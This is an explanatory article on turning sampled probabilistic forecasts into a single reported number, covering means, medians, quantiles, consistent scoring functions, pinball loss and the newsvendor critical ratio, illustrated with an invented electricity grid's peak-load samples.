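# Choosing which percentile of a sampled forecast to report when over- and under-forecasting have different costs

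## Samples, percentiles and the costs of error

Many forecasting models return a set of possible values for a future quantity, but whoever acts on the forecast usually needs one number, or a lower and an upper bound. For example, an electricity grid's model might return twenty or a thousand possible values for tomorrow's peak load, the demand for power in the early-evening hour when it is usually highest. The grid's operators have to settle on one figure before they can schedule power stations. They might take the average, the middle value, or something near the top, and even on a small grid these can be 10 or 20 megawatts (MW) apart. The choice depends on the costs of guessing too low and too high, which the model's output does not include.

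The same problem arises well outside electricity. In *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey of forecasting methods, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) mention health authorities planning hospital capacity and financial firms whose risk lies in extreme outcomes rather than the expected one. Single-number forecasts persist nonetheless, which Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, attributes to decision-making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and tradition. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on business forecasting, many organisations use only single-number forecasts, and one result is that firms often require the same safety stock for products whose sales differ greatly in predictability.

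### Twenty possible loads

A sample is one possible future value drawn from a forecasting model. Suppose that the model for a small, invented grid returns these twenty samples of tomorrow's peak-hour load, in MW and in rising order:

88, 91, 93, 95, 96, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105, 107, 109, 112, 116, 121, 128, 140

For the trough hour, in the middle of the night, it returns these:

40, 44, 47, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 64, 66, 70

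Each set of samples approximates a predictive distribution, the probabilities that a forecast gives to all possible outcomes. The twenty samples have equal weight, so each accounts for 5% of the probability. Four of them are above 115 MW, so the forecast gives a 20% chance that the peak-hour load exceeds 115 MW.

A model that forecasts the whole day draws sample paths. Each path is one possible future for the series, with a value for every time step, so its trough-hour and peak-hour loads belong together. Sorting each hour separately, as in the two lists above, loses that link, so the lists don't show whether the 140 MW evening followed a busy night or a quiet one. The link is essential for some questions. *GluonTS* (Alexandrov, Benidis et al., 2019), which describes Amazon's open-source forecasting library, gives the example of a retailer who wants to know total sales over several days.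 The retailer adds up each path to get samples of the total.

The point forecast is the number that goes into the report. One candidate is the mean of the twenty peak-hour samples, which is 2,101 / 20 = 105.05 MW.

The other candidates are quantiles. The quantile at level τ (also called a percentile, with the level as a percentage) is the value that the outcome should not exceed with probability τ. With samples, it is the smallest sample that has at least a share τ of all the samples at or below it. In symbols, if F(y) is the share of samples at or below y, then

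Q(τ) = the smallest sample y for which F(y) ≥ τ.

Reading one off is a matter of counting. For the 80th percentile of the peak-hour load, 0.8 × 20 = 16, so one counts up to the sixteenth sample and finds 112 MW. The fifteenth, 109, will not do, since only 75% of the samples lie at or below it. The 10th percentile is the second sample and the 90th is the eighteenth. The median is the quantile at level 0.5, the tenth sample. (Spreadsheets often average the two middle values of an even-sized set, which would give 101.5 for the peak hour; the definition above picks out 101.)

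| Number reported | Position in the sorted list | Peak hour (MW) | Trough hour (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2nd | 91 | 44 |
| Median | 10th | 101 | 55 |
| 80th percentile | 16th | 112 | 61 |
| 90th percentile | 18th | 121 | 64 |
| Mean | – | 105.05 | 55.4 |

In the trough hour the mean and the median nearly coincide because the samples spread about equally far in both directions, with the lowest and the highest each 15 MW from the median. The peak-hour samples are lopsided, with the lowest 13 MW below the median of 101 MW and the highest 39 MW above it. The distances from the median add up to 133 MW for the samples above it and only 52 MW for those below. The difference of 81 MW, divided by twenty samples, is the 4.05 MW by which the mean exceeds the median. The 140 MW sample alone accounts for almost half of that. Had it been 180 MW, the mean would have been another 2 MW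 higher and the median would have been the same. Thirteen of the twenty samples lie below the mean, so a control room that reports 105 MW as "the middle of the forecast" is reporting a value that the load will exceed only about one time in three.

The under-forecast cost applies to each unit by which the outcome exceeds the reported number, and the over-forecast cost to each unit by which it falls short. If the control room reports 101 MW and the load is 121 MW, the control room is 20 MW short and pays the under-forecast cost 20 times, perhaps as the extra price of emergency power. If the load is 91 MW, the control room has 10 MW too many and pays the over-forecast cost 10 times, in fuel and wages for a station that did not need to run. When costs grow in proportion to the error, as they do here, these two per-unit costs determine which percentile is cheapest on average.

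### Where the samples come from

Models represent a predictive distribution in four main ways, and the one used limits what a user can read from the forecast.

The textbook section *Prediction intervals* describes a simulation method that starts with a model that predicts only one step ahead and a record of its past errors. To build a path, the forecaster draws one of those errors at random, adds it to the prediction for the next step, treats the sum as the actual value, and does the same for each later step. Repeating the whole process gives many paths. This method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Simulation can also start from a full statistical model of the series. Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, produced 5,000 synthetic futures of a supermarket's pasta sales over rolling 14-day periods. A shop can use paths like these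 to estimate, for example, the number of days on which an item will not sell at all.

Autoregressive sampling also moves forward one step at a time, but it doesn't need to reuse past errors because the model supplies a full set of probabilities for the next value. Chronos-T5 works this way. It is a time-series foundation model, meaning its developers pretrained it on many series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. It divides the range of possible values into bins and computes a probability for each. The software then draws a bin at random according to those probabilities and feeds the result back in as the latest observation. Alexandrov and colleagues note that autoregressive models naturally produce a collection of paths, 1,000 for instance.

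A model that uses a fitted distribution outputs the parameters of a standard mathematical curve for each time step. Lag-Llama, another foundation model, uses a Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but gives more probability to extreme values. Software can calculate any quantile of a simple curve directly from a formula, but it often draws samples anyway. The benchmark *It's TIME* (2026), for example, draws 100 samples from each fitted-distribution model it tests.

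The remaining method uses no samples; the model directly outputs the values of a few quantiles at levels its developers fixed in advance, called the quantile grid. In *It's TIME*, the grid has nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A control room that wanted the 80th percentile could read it directly from the output, but the 95th would usually be missing. The control room would also have no sample paths from which to compute a daily total.

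The boundaries between these categories are not clean. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts current models into four slightly different groups. It has separate groups for models that assign probabilities to bins and for models such as Sundial, which generates entire paths and whose distribution is accessible only through them. It also notes that a model with a fitted curve may need sampling for later time steps, where the distribution no longer has to follow the curve. Earlier versions of Chronos and Moirai are listed under binned probabilities and fitted curves, respectively, while Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 are listed under direct quantiles. A user who upgrades may therefore get nine quantiles per hour instead of a set of paths.

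Samples and distributions are largely interchangeable. Tong and Wang (2025), in *AI Foundation Model for Time Series with Innovations Representation*, observe that one can draw samples from a known distribution and estimate a distribution from enough samples. Either can be used to calculate a mean, a median or any other summary, but neither determines which summary to report.

### Forecast and decision

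Organisations often confuse forecasting what may happen with deciding what to prepare for, so textbooks separate the two. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* distinguishes forecasting, which aims at accuracy, from goals, which are what one would like to happen, and from planning, which responds to both. Berry and West go further, treating the full predictive distribution as the forecast and any single number taken from it as a decision that the forecaster should be able to justify by the losses at stake.

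Gneiting sets out the standard theory behind that view. Its inputs are a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, a list of possible actions, and a loss for each combination of action and outcome. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. In this case, the action is the number of megawatts to prepare for. For each candidate number, the control room can work out the cost under each of the twenty samples and average the twenty results. It then chooses the number with the lowest average cost.

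The costs of over- and under-forecasting determine which percentile to report, and the samples determine its value in megawatts. Two departments can therefore use the same twenty samples and properly report different numbers. A department that must prevent power shortages might report 121 MW, while one that loses equally from over- and under-forecasting might report 101 MW. If tomorrow's weather becomes more certain and the samples draw closer together, the first department's number will probably fall even though its costs have not changed.

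Grid operators publish pairs of percentiles. ISO New England, which runs the grid in the northeastern United States, issues a "50/50" and a "90/10" forecast of the season's highest hourly demand. Demand has an even chance of exceeding the first and a 10% chance of exceeding the second (American Public Power Association, 2026), so they are the median and 90th percentile of the seasonal peak. For summer 2026, ISO New England's *New England power system prepared for summer heat* (2026) put the peak at 25,228 MW in normal weather and 26,473 MW in hotter weather, a gap of 1,245 MW. For the following winter, its *New England Expected To Have Sufficient Electricity Supplies This Winter* gives 20,483 and 21,457 MW, a gap of only 974 MW. The percentiles are the same in both seasons, but the gap in megawatts depends on the forecast.

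The operator had 28,717 MW of resources ready for the summer. That figure is not a percentile of demand, because it also has to cover required reserves, and a power station can fail on the hottest day. By early July, demand had reached 25,351 MW, a little above the median forecast, according to ISO New England's *Hot weather updates* (2026). This does not make the 90/10 figure a bad forecast or the reserve a waste, because both concerned what could happen, and one summer provides very little evidence about whether 10% was the right probability.

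A number without such a label is much harder to use. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that forecasters asked for their "best prediction" may report a mean, a median or some other quantile, and that the recipient cannot tell which. Judging the forecasters afterwards does not help unless the measure of error fits what they were asked for. Gneiting demonstrates this with a simulated asset price and three forecasters over 100,000 days. One knows the process that generates the price and reports the true mean each day. The other two ignore the data. The optimist always reports 5 and the pessimist always reports 0.05. The informed forecaster wins comfortably on average squared error. But the pessimist does very slightly better on average absolute error (the plain size of the miss), at 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist wins on relative error (the miss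 divided by the forecast). With the same knowledge but a number chosen to suit each measure, the informed forecaster scores 0.86 on absolute error and beats both rivals on relative error as well.

Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either how their errors will be scored or which feature of the distribution to report. Grid operators specify the feature when they attach a probability to a peak-load forecast. For example, CAISO, California's grid operator, labels the peak forecast in its *2026 summer loads and resources assessment* (2026) "1-in-2". The published number is a median, because actual peak load has a 50% chance of being higher.

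## When the median is the right number to report

California's "1-in-2" peak is a median, and many forecasting models also return the median by default. Whether the median suits the user depends on how much worse a miss becomes as it gets larger. If a miss of 20 MW is exactly twice as bad as one of 10 MW, whether the forecast is too high or too low, no other number does better on average than the median. If it is four times as bad, the best number is the mean. Both results have short proofs and can be checked by hand with twenty samples.

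### What the mean and the median minimise

Squared error charges for the square of the miss, so 20 MW costs four times as much as 10 MW. Let x be the reported number, y a sample and m the mean of the samples. Each miss y − x splits into two parts, y − m and m − x. Squaring their sum and averaging over the samples gives

average of (y − x)² = average of (y − m)² + (m − x)².

The cross term drops out because the signed distances from the mean add up to zero. The first term on the right is the same whatever the control room reports. The second is zero when x equals m and positive otherwise, so the mean gives the smallest average squared error. For the peak-hour samples, that error is 160.65 at the mean of 105.05 MW and 177.05 at the median of 101 MW. The difference is 4.05², which matches the formula.

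Absolute error is the size of the miss in megawatts, and the median minimizes its average. Suppose the control room plans to report 100 MW and considers 101 instead. Eleven samples lie above 100, so the move brings the number 1 MW closer to each of them and 1 MW further from the other nine. The total miss falls by 2 MW, which lowers the average from 9.35 to 9.25 MW. Moving to 102 brings the number closer to ten samples and further from ten, so the average stays the same, and moving to 103 increases it. Raising the number reduces the average miss as long as more than half of the samples lie above it, which stops being true at the median. Because the number of samples here is even, any number from 101 to 102 does equally well, including the 101.5 that a spreadsheet gives as the median. Reporting the mean gives an average miss of about 9.77 MW.

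At 105.05 MW, the misses add up to 97.65 MW on each side, even though seven samples lie above it and thirteen below. At 101 MW, the samples split almost evenly, with ten above and nine below, but the misses on each side add up to different totals.

### How an uninformed forecaster can win

Because of how the price is generated in Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist had a lower absolute error than the informed forecaster despite knowing nothing about the asset. Each day's price is the square of a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance of that draw is 0.05, plus 0.20 times the previous day's price, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, so volatile days tend to cluster. The mean of the price equals the variance of the draw, so the informed forecaster, whom Gneiting calls the statistician, reports that variance. The optimist always reports 5 and the pessimist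 always reports 0.05.

The table gives all the average errors, including percentage error, which divides the miss by the outcome instead of the forecast. Percentage and relative errors are written as multiples, so 1.00 means 100%. The last row is for a statistician who picks the best number for each error measure.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
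|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician, told the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist has a lower absolute error than the statistician because most prices are small and a few are very large. The large ones pull the mean up so far that the price is below it on about two days in three. The statistician, who reports the mean, therefore forecasts too high on most days and has an average absolute error of 0.97. The pessimist misses by nearly the whole price every day, but the price averages only about 1, so the average miss is 0.96. The median minimizes expected absolute error, but neither forecaster reports it. For this process the median is 0.455 times the mean, and a statistician who reports it has an average absolute error of 0.86.

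Under percentage error, the best policy is to report the smallest positive number available. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of the outcome, but a forecast that is too high has no such limit, and on a day when the price is almost zero, even a modest forecast is thousands of times too large. Gneiting's statistician reports 0.0000000001 every day and scores 1.00, which means missing by the entire price. Relative error penalizes low forecasts instead, and the best number to report is 2.366 times the mean. So the same person with the same knowledge would report anything from almost zero to more than twice the mean, depending on the measure.

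Percentage error is common in business forecasting. In a 2007 survey, one of several that Gneiting collects, 44% of respondents used it, 36% used absolute error and 9% used squared error. How much harm it does depends on the quantity being forecast. For the peak-hour samples, the number with the lowest average percentage error is 101 MW, the same as the median, because the load never comes near zero. Percentage error does more harm for a product that sells once a week, because its sales are often at or near zero.

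The general requirement is that the error measure and the requested number fit together, and the technical term for a fitting measure is a consistent scoring function. A scoring function S(x, y) assigns a penalty to a forecast x when the outcome is y. It is consistent for a feature of the distribution, such as the mean, if reporting that feature gives the lowest expected penalty whatever the distribution happens to be. In symbols, with t as the true value of the feature,

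expected S(t, Y) ≤ expected S(x, Y) for every forecast x and every distribution of the outcome Y.

A scoring function is strictly consistent for a feature of a distribution if only that feature minimizes the expected score. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean if the variance is finite, and absolute error is consistent for the median.

Some features of a distribution have no strictly consistent error measure. One is the sum of two different quantiles, so the midpoint between the 10th and 90th percentiles generally has none either. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) explains that no error measure is strictly consistent for the mode, the most likely value, across all continuous distributions with a single highest peak. Average error is therefore not a proper way to score forecasts when a manager asks for "the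 most likely load".

### The median as a default

When nobody knows the costs of error, the median is useful because a few extreme samples hardly affect it, as the 140 MW sample showed. It is also easy to explain, because the outcome is as likely to be above it as below. Users can check that claim by counting how often past outcomes fell on each side of the reported median.

The median also converts correctly from one scale to another. Suppose a model works with the logarithm of the load and operators need megawatts. Taking logarithms keeps the samples in the same order, so the tenth sample is still the tenth, and converting the median of the logarithms back gives 101 MW again. Averaging the logarithms of the twenty samples and converting back gives about 104.3 MW, but the mean of the original samples is 105.05 MW. The median converts correctly under any rescaling that preserves the order,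 such as a conversion from load to a price that rises with load.

These are good reasons to make the median the default, but they concern convenience and stability more than the decision. The median makes a miss equally likely on either side, but the misses on one side can be larger. At 101 MW, the control room would be short on half of the evenings by an average of 13.3 MW, while its average surplus on the others would be under 6 MW. If a missing megawatt costs the control room more than a spare one, it should report a higher percentile.

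### When the median is zero

The median fails most visibly for things that rarely happen. One supermarket pasta product in Berry and West's data sold an average of 0.9 packs a day but none on 52% of days, so its median daily sales were zero. Another sold none on 91% of days. A shop that stocked the median every day would never stock either product, although customers buy more than 300 packs of the first one a year.

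A forecast that distinguishes between days does somewhat better, but its median still leaves out most of the information in it. In Berry and West's model, the chance of selling at least one pack of the first product ranged from about 30% to 80%, depending on the day. The median is zero whether that chance is 30% or 49%, but at 51% it is at least one pack.

Current foundation models have the same weakness. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, tested twelve of them on five collections of series with many zeros: Amazon customers' purchases, two sets of shop sales, New York taxi pickups and Wikipedia page views. Each model received a year of daily history or two weeks of hourly history and forecast the next 64 steps. The researchers ranked those steps by forecast value and measured how well the ranking picked out the steps with any activity, scoring only periods that contained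 both active and inactive steps.

Seven of the twelve models report a median as their point forecast. Outside the Amazon data, their forecasts were near zero at all 64 steps in 11% to 54% of the scored periods, where near zero means below 1% of the average non-zero value in the series' recent history. On the Amazon data, where almost nine in ten steps were zeros, the range was 66% to 91%. Every period with a near-zero forecast contained at least one event. The other five models report a mean of samples or some other point output, and outside the Amazon data their forecasts were near zero in at most 2% of periods.

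The obvious remedy is to replace the median with another summary of the same distribution. When Schoess and von Wangenheim used the average of nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the ranking clearly improved in 27 of 35 comparisons. The largest gain over a simple reference, such as a seasonal pattern, rose from 0.031 to 0.057 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

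That is still a small gain, and zero medians cannot fully explain the poor rankings, since the five models that seldom forecast zero did no better against the reference. The mean is not ideal for ranking either. It multiplies the chance of an event by its expected size, so a small chance of a large order can outrank a good chance of a small one. Someone deciding when to send a repair crew needs the chance of any event, which is the share of samples above zero. This chance is hard to recover from nine fixed quantiles, and the approximation that Schoess and von Wangenheim tried ranked events worse than the ordinary point forecast in 48 of 50 comparisons.

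The sum of daily medians is also generally not the median of the total. If the first pasta product has a 52% chance of selling nothing on each of the next fourteen days, every daily median is zero, and so is their sum. But if the days are independent, the chance of selling nothing in the whole fortnight is roughly one in 9,000. Daily means can be summed, so fourteen days at a mean of 0.9 packs give a mean of 12.6 packs for the fortnight. A buyer who needs a fortnightly order from daily forecasts should sum the means, or total each sample path over the fortnight and take the median of those totals.

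### Forecasts that arrive without a label

Many published forecasts are not labelled as a mean, a median or another statistic. Economists have tried to work out afterwards which one was reported, and their results suggest that guessing is unreliable.

The most direct evidence comes from forecasters who supply both a single number and a distribution. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) compares the two for economic growth and inflation in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Most single numbers were close to the centre of the same person's distribution. Those that differed tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the person's own mean, median or mode. A user who took these numbers for medians would usually be nearly right, but the errors would tend towards optimism.

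When researchers have only the single numbers people reported, they have to compare them with what happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues test whether forecast errors are unrelated to information the forecaster already had, as they should be if the forecaster used it well, with separate versions of the test for the mean, the median and the mode. They applied it to nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve survey that asks people what they expect their annual earnings to be in four months. The answers were compatible with the mode but not with the mean or the median, so people apparently gave their most likely income. For someone with a steady job and a small risk of losing it, that would be their present salary, and the average of many such answers would overstate what the group will earn.

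The same test gave a different result for the Federal Reserve staff's growth forecasts, known as the Greenbook forecasts. They were compatible with the mean, but the test rejected the median and the mode.

Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2021), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, looked at Greenbook forecasts from another angle. They treated each forecast as a quantile and estimated its level, using 176 quarters from 1969 to 2012. The forecasts issued near the end of the preceding quarter fitted a constant level of 0.59, with a standard error of 0.04. They were therefore a little higher than a median would have been. For forecasts issued around the middle of that quarter, no constant level fitted well (the p-value was 0.07, and the researchers took this as a rejection). A level that rises with the forecast itself did fit:

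level = Φ(−0.10 + 0.11 × predicted growth in percent),

where Φ converts a value on the standard bell curve into a probability. A forecast of zero growth then corresponds to the 46th percentile, 3% growth to the 59th and 6% growth to the 71st. In other words, when the staff predicted a boom, growth came in below their number about seven times in ten. For predicted recessions the estimated level drops below one half, but the data are too thin there to exclude a median except in extreme cases.

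Schmidt and colleagues offer several explanations without deciding between them. The staff may have preferred to err in different directions in good times and bad, overreacted to news, or underestimated how strongly policy would push growth back towards its usual rate. Only the first is a choice of percentile, and the other two are forecasting mistakes that look like such a choice.

The two studies of the Greenbook do not necessarily conflict. A mean has no fixed percentile, because its position depends on how lopsided the distribution is. In the invented samples, 65% of the peak-hour values lie below their mean, compared with 50% of the trough-hour values. A forecaster who always reported the mean could therefore appear to be changing percentiles. It is unclear whether this explains the Greenbook pattern, since nobody outside recorded the distributions that the staff had in mind. Even four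 decades of quarterly forecasts from a well-documented institution do not show which statistic was reported, so the recipient of an unlabelled load forecast has little chance of working that out from last winter's errors.

### Who should choose

For the reported number to reflect the costs of error, someone has to combine those costs with the forecast distribution. Gneiting allows the forecaster to do this if they know the penalty beforehand. This is practical because scheduling software usually has one field for tomorrow's load, and the forecaster knows the samples best. Recipients of a full distribution may also use the mean out of habit, or pick whichever percentile supports the plan they already have.

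One argument against building costs into a forecast is that it often has several users. In a supermarket, an accountant who projects revenue by adding up thousands of products needs the mean for each. The person who fills the shelves has to weigh lost sales against the cost of unsold stock, so will want a quantile instead. No single number serves both, and neither can calculate the number they need from the other's. Costs can also change when the forecast doesn't, such as when the price of emergency power doubles overnight. If the costs are built into the forecast, somebody has to tell the forecaster about each change, and some users will not want to disclose what a shortage costs them.

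When a forecast has one user and settled costs, it hardly matters whether the forecaster or the user chooses the percentile, because both would choose the same number. When there are several users or the costs shift, the case is stronger for publishing the distribution, or at least a few labelled percentiles, and letting whoever bears the cost choose. This works only if someone who receives the forecast actually makes that choice. Otherwise the forecaster should name a default and explain why.

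The worst arrangement is for the forecaster and the user to each choose a percentile without knowing that the other has done so. Suppose the forecaster on the invented grid reports the 80th percentile, 112 MW, as "the forecast". The control room also wants the 80th percentile, but it takes 112 MW for the median. It knows that the 80th percentile is about 11 MW above the median on evenings like this one, so it adds 11 MW and prepares for 123 MW. Eighteen of the twenty samples are at or below 123 MW, so the chance of a shortage is 10% instead of the intended 20%.

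| Load prepared for | Chance of a shortage | Average shortage (MW) | Average surplus (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 MW, one margin | 20% | 2.85 | 9.80 |
| 123 MW, margin added twice | 10% | 1.10 | 19.05 |

The second margin almost doubles the average surplus, from 9.80 to 19.05 MW, but reduces the average shortage by only 1.75 MW. Nobody decided that this trade-off was worthwhile. The mistake is hard to spot later, because the evenings pass without a shortage and the forecast just seems a bit high. If the control room does notice, it may start lowering every forecast it receives, and then a forecaster who switches to reporting the actual median will leave it short.

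A label of a few lines prevents this. For the number above it could read:

> The forecast load for the peak hour, 18:00–19:00 on 14 January, is 112 MW. This is the 80th percentile of the model's twenty samples, so the forecast gives a 20% chance of a higher load. The figure includes no further safety margin. The median is 101 MW. The forecast was issued at 09:00 on 13 January.

Stating the percentile lets readers with different costs see that the number may not suit them, and the median gives them a starting point. The sentence about the margin matters most when a person has adjusted the model's output, and it should then include the size of the adjustment in megawatts. If the reported number is a mean, the label should identify it as one and include the share of samples above it, which is 35% for 105 MW in this peak hour.

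## Turning the costs of error into a percentile

The 80th percentile in that label is the right number for a control room that loses four times as much on a missing megawatt as on a spare one. Write cu for the under-forecast cost and co for the over-forecast cost, both per megawatt. The number with the lowest expected cost is then the quantile at level

τ = cu / (cu + co),

which is the cost-optimal level. With cu = 4 and co = 1 it is 4/5, or the 80th percentile. The formula assumes that every megawatt of error in a given direction costs the same.

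### One more megawatt

Suppose the control room plans to report x and considers going 1 MW higher. If the load Y turns out to be above x, the extra megawatt removes a megawatt of shortage and saves cu. Otherwise it is one more spare megawatt and costs co. The increase pays as long as

cu × P(Y above x) > co × P(Y at or below x).

As x rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The two sides are equal when the probability of an outcome at or below x is cu / (cu + co).

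In the peak-hour samples, ten of the twenty values are above 101 MW, so raising the forecast by another megawatt from there saves 4 × 0.50 = 2.00 on average and costs 1 × 0.50 = 0.50. At 109 MW, five samples are higher, so the saving is 1.00 and the cost is 0.75. At 112 MW, both are 0.80. At 116 MW, another megawatt would save only 0.60 and cost 0.85.

| Number reported | Average shortage (MW) | Average surplus (MW) | Average cost |
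|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 101 MW | 6.65 | 2.60 | 29.20 |
| Mean, 105.05 MW | 4.88 | 4.88 | 24.41 |
| 80th percentile, 112 MW | 2.85 | 9.80 | 21.20 |
| 90th percentile, 121 MW | 1.30 | 17.25 | 22.45 |
| Largest sample, 140 MW | 0 | 34.95 | 34.95 |

Reporting 112 MW instead of the median cuts the average cost by 27%. Reporting the largest sample costs more than reporting the median, which treats over- and under-forecasting as equally costly.

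Because exactly 80% of the samples lie at or below 112 MW, every number from 112 to 116 has the same average cost of 21.20. *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2024) describes such an interval of equally good values, from which the smallest is chosen only by convention. At 116 MW the chance of a shortage is 15% instead of 20%, so control room operators with other reasons to avoid shortages can choose 116 MW without raising the average cost.

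Economists first worked this out for stocks of money and goods. Edgeworth applied it to a bank's reserves in *The mathematical theory of banking*, read to the British Association in 1886 and published in 1888. Arrow, Harris and Marschak gave the general version for inventories in *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), comparing the cost of buying and storing one more unit with the expected benefit of having it. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing demand. They call cu / (cu + co) the critical ratio. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) uses the newsvendor problem as the prototype for planning scientific computing jobs that run across several facilities.

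### Pinball loss

Statisticians came to the same formula from another direction. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, wanted to estimate quantiles that depend on other variables, such as a load that depends on temperature. Sorting doesn't work there, because hardly any two past evenings had the same temperature. But a quantile is also the solution to a minimization problem, and that version carries over. The penalty to minimize is the pinball loss:

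- τ × (y − x) when the outcome y is above the forecast x;
- (1 − τ) × (x − y) when the outcome is at or below it.

At τ = 0.8, the pinball loss counts each missing megawatt as 0.8 and each spare one as 0.2. These weights are the control room's costs of 4 and 1 divided by five, so the same forecast minimizes both the average pinball loss and the average cost. At 112 MW, the average pinball loss is 4.24, a fifth of the average cost of 21.20. At τ = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, which is why the median minimizes the average absolute error.

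Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, recalls that he and Bassett began in the mid-1970s with the observation that a line fitted by minimizing pinball loss splits past data in the proportions set by τ. A line fitted at τ = 0.8 leaves roughly 80% of past observations below it. The method doesn't require knowing the shape of the distribution. A developer can therefore train a model to output the 80th percentile directly by minimizing pinball loss, and a control room can use the same loss to score the percentiles it receives.

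### Costs that depend on the load

The formula holds for a wider class of costs than the constant ones above. Take any increasing function g and suppose that errors cost

- cu × (g(y) − g(x)) when the outcome is above the forecast;
- co × (g(x) − g(y)) when it is at or below it.

The best number to report is still the quantile at cu / (cu + co). The costs are proportional to the error on the scale of g, a form known as generalized piecewise linear, so this quantile is best on that scale. Because g keeps values in the same order, converting back gives the same quantile on the original scale. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) also reviews the converse, that under mild conditions a quantile is the best forecast for every distribution only if the costs have this form.

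Suppose that on the invented grid, cheap stations cover the first 110 MW and expensive ones cover the rest. Below 110 MW, a spare megawatt costs 1 and a missing megawatt costs 4. Above it, they cost 3 and 12. Errors are three times as expensive at high loads, but a missing megawatt always costs four times as much as a spare one, so 112 MW is still the best number to report.

If a missing megawatt costs 4 at any load but the cost of a spare one still rises from 1 to 3 at 110 MW, the ratio between the two costs changes there and the formula fails. Going from 110 to 111 MW would save 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 on average and cost 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, so the control room should stop at 110. The formula therefore requires the ratio between the two costs to be the same at every level of load.

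### From cost ratios to percentiles and back

| Cost of a missing unit relative to a spare one | Cost-optimal level | Peak-hour number (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 107 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 109 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 112 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 121 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 128 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 140 |

The table can also be read from right to left to find the cost ratio a percentile implies, because cu / co = τ / (1 − τ). A control room that reports the 95th percentile is acting as if a missing megawatt costs 19 times as much as a spare one, even if nobody has said so. Similarly, *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) notes that choosing the quantile level of a weather forecast implicitly sets the user's cost ratio.

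Converting a percentile back into the cost ratio it implies is a good way to examine somebody else's choice. A small change in percentile has little effect on the ratio near the middle of the range but a large effect near the top. Moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile raises the implied ratio of under-forecasting cost to over-forecasting cost from 19 to 99, although it sounds like a modest extra precaution. Anyone who asks for the 99th percentile "to be safe" should be able to explain why one missing megawatt is as bad as 99 spare ones.

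### Estimating the two costs

Each cost is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with a perfect forecast. People often get the under-forecast cost wrong by leaving out the money they saved. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues consider a user who can buy protection at C per unit and loses L for every unit left unprotected. When the user is a unit short, the loss is L, but protecting that unit would have cost C, so the forecast error cost only L − C. A spare unit of protection costs C. The level is therefore

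τ = (L − C) / L = 1 − C / L.

If the control room pays 1 per megawatt for capacity arranged a day ahead and 5 for emergency power, its under-forecast cost is 4.

For goods, the under-forecast cost is usually the lost margin and the over-forecast cost is whatever the seller cannot recover. Siegel and Wagner (2021), in *Profit Estimation Error in the Newsvendor Model Under a Parametric Demand Distribution*, give the example of a product that sells for $100, costs $40 and is worthless if left over. A missed sale loses $60 and an unsold unit loses $40, so the level is 0.60. Counting the whole price as the cost of a missed sale would give 0.71. If the seller could clear leftovers at $20 each, an unsold unit would lose $20 and the level would be 0.75.

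An emergency supply can greatly lower the right percentile. Siegel and Wagner let the same seller place a second order at $48 a unit once demand is known. Being a unit short then costs only the $8 premium, so the level falls to 8 / 48, about the 17th percentile. With the demand distribution they estimate, the best first order drops from 167 units to 33. The arrangement also has a fixed cost of $5,500, which affects whether it is worth having but not the percentile, since the seller pays it whatever the size of the first order.

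When the damage from a shortage has no price, Arrow and colleagues suggest starting from the cost and the poorer performance of emergency substitutes, which even a hospital or a navy can usually estimate. For a shop, they propose counting the future business lost when some disappointed customers never come back as the penalty. Pury (2025), in *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem*, adds what he calls frustrated sales, in which a shop opens with stock but cannot supply everyone, or supplies someone with only part of what they wanted. A shop that counts only the days it started empty will miss these shortages.

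Sales records don't show the sales a shop loses when it runs out of stock. If a shop stocks 30 loaves and sells them all by noon, the till records 30 whether customers wanted 31 or 60. Multiplying the cost per missed sale by the recorded shortages therefore gives too small a figure, and a forecasting model trained on those records will produce samples that are too low. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, prove that if the shop never stocked as much as the best quantity, no method can guarantee finding that quantity, even with unlimited sales records. A shop in that position has to stock more for a while or find some other record of what people asked for.

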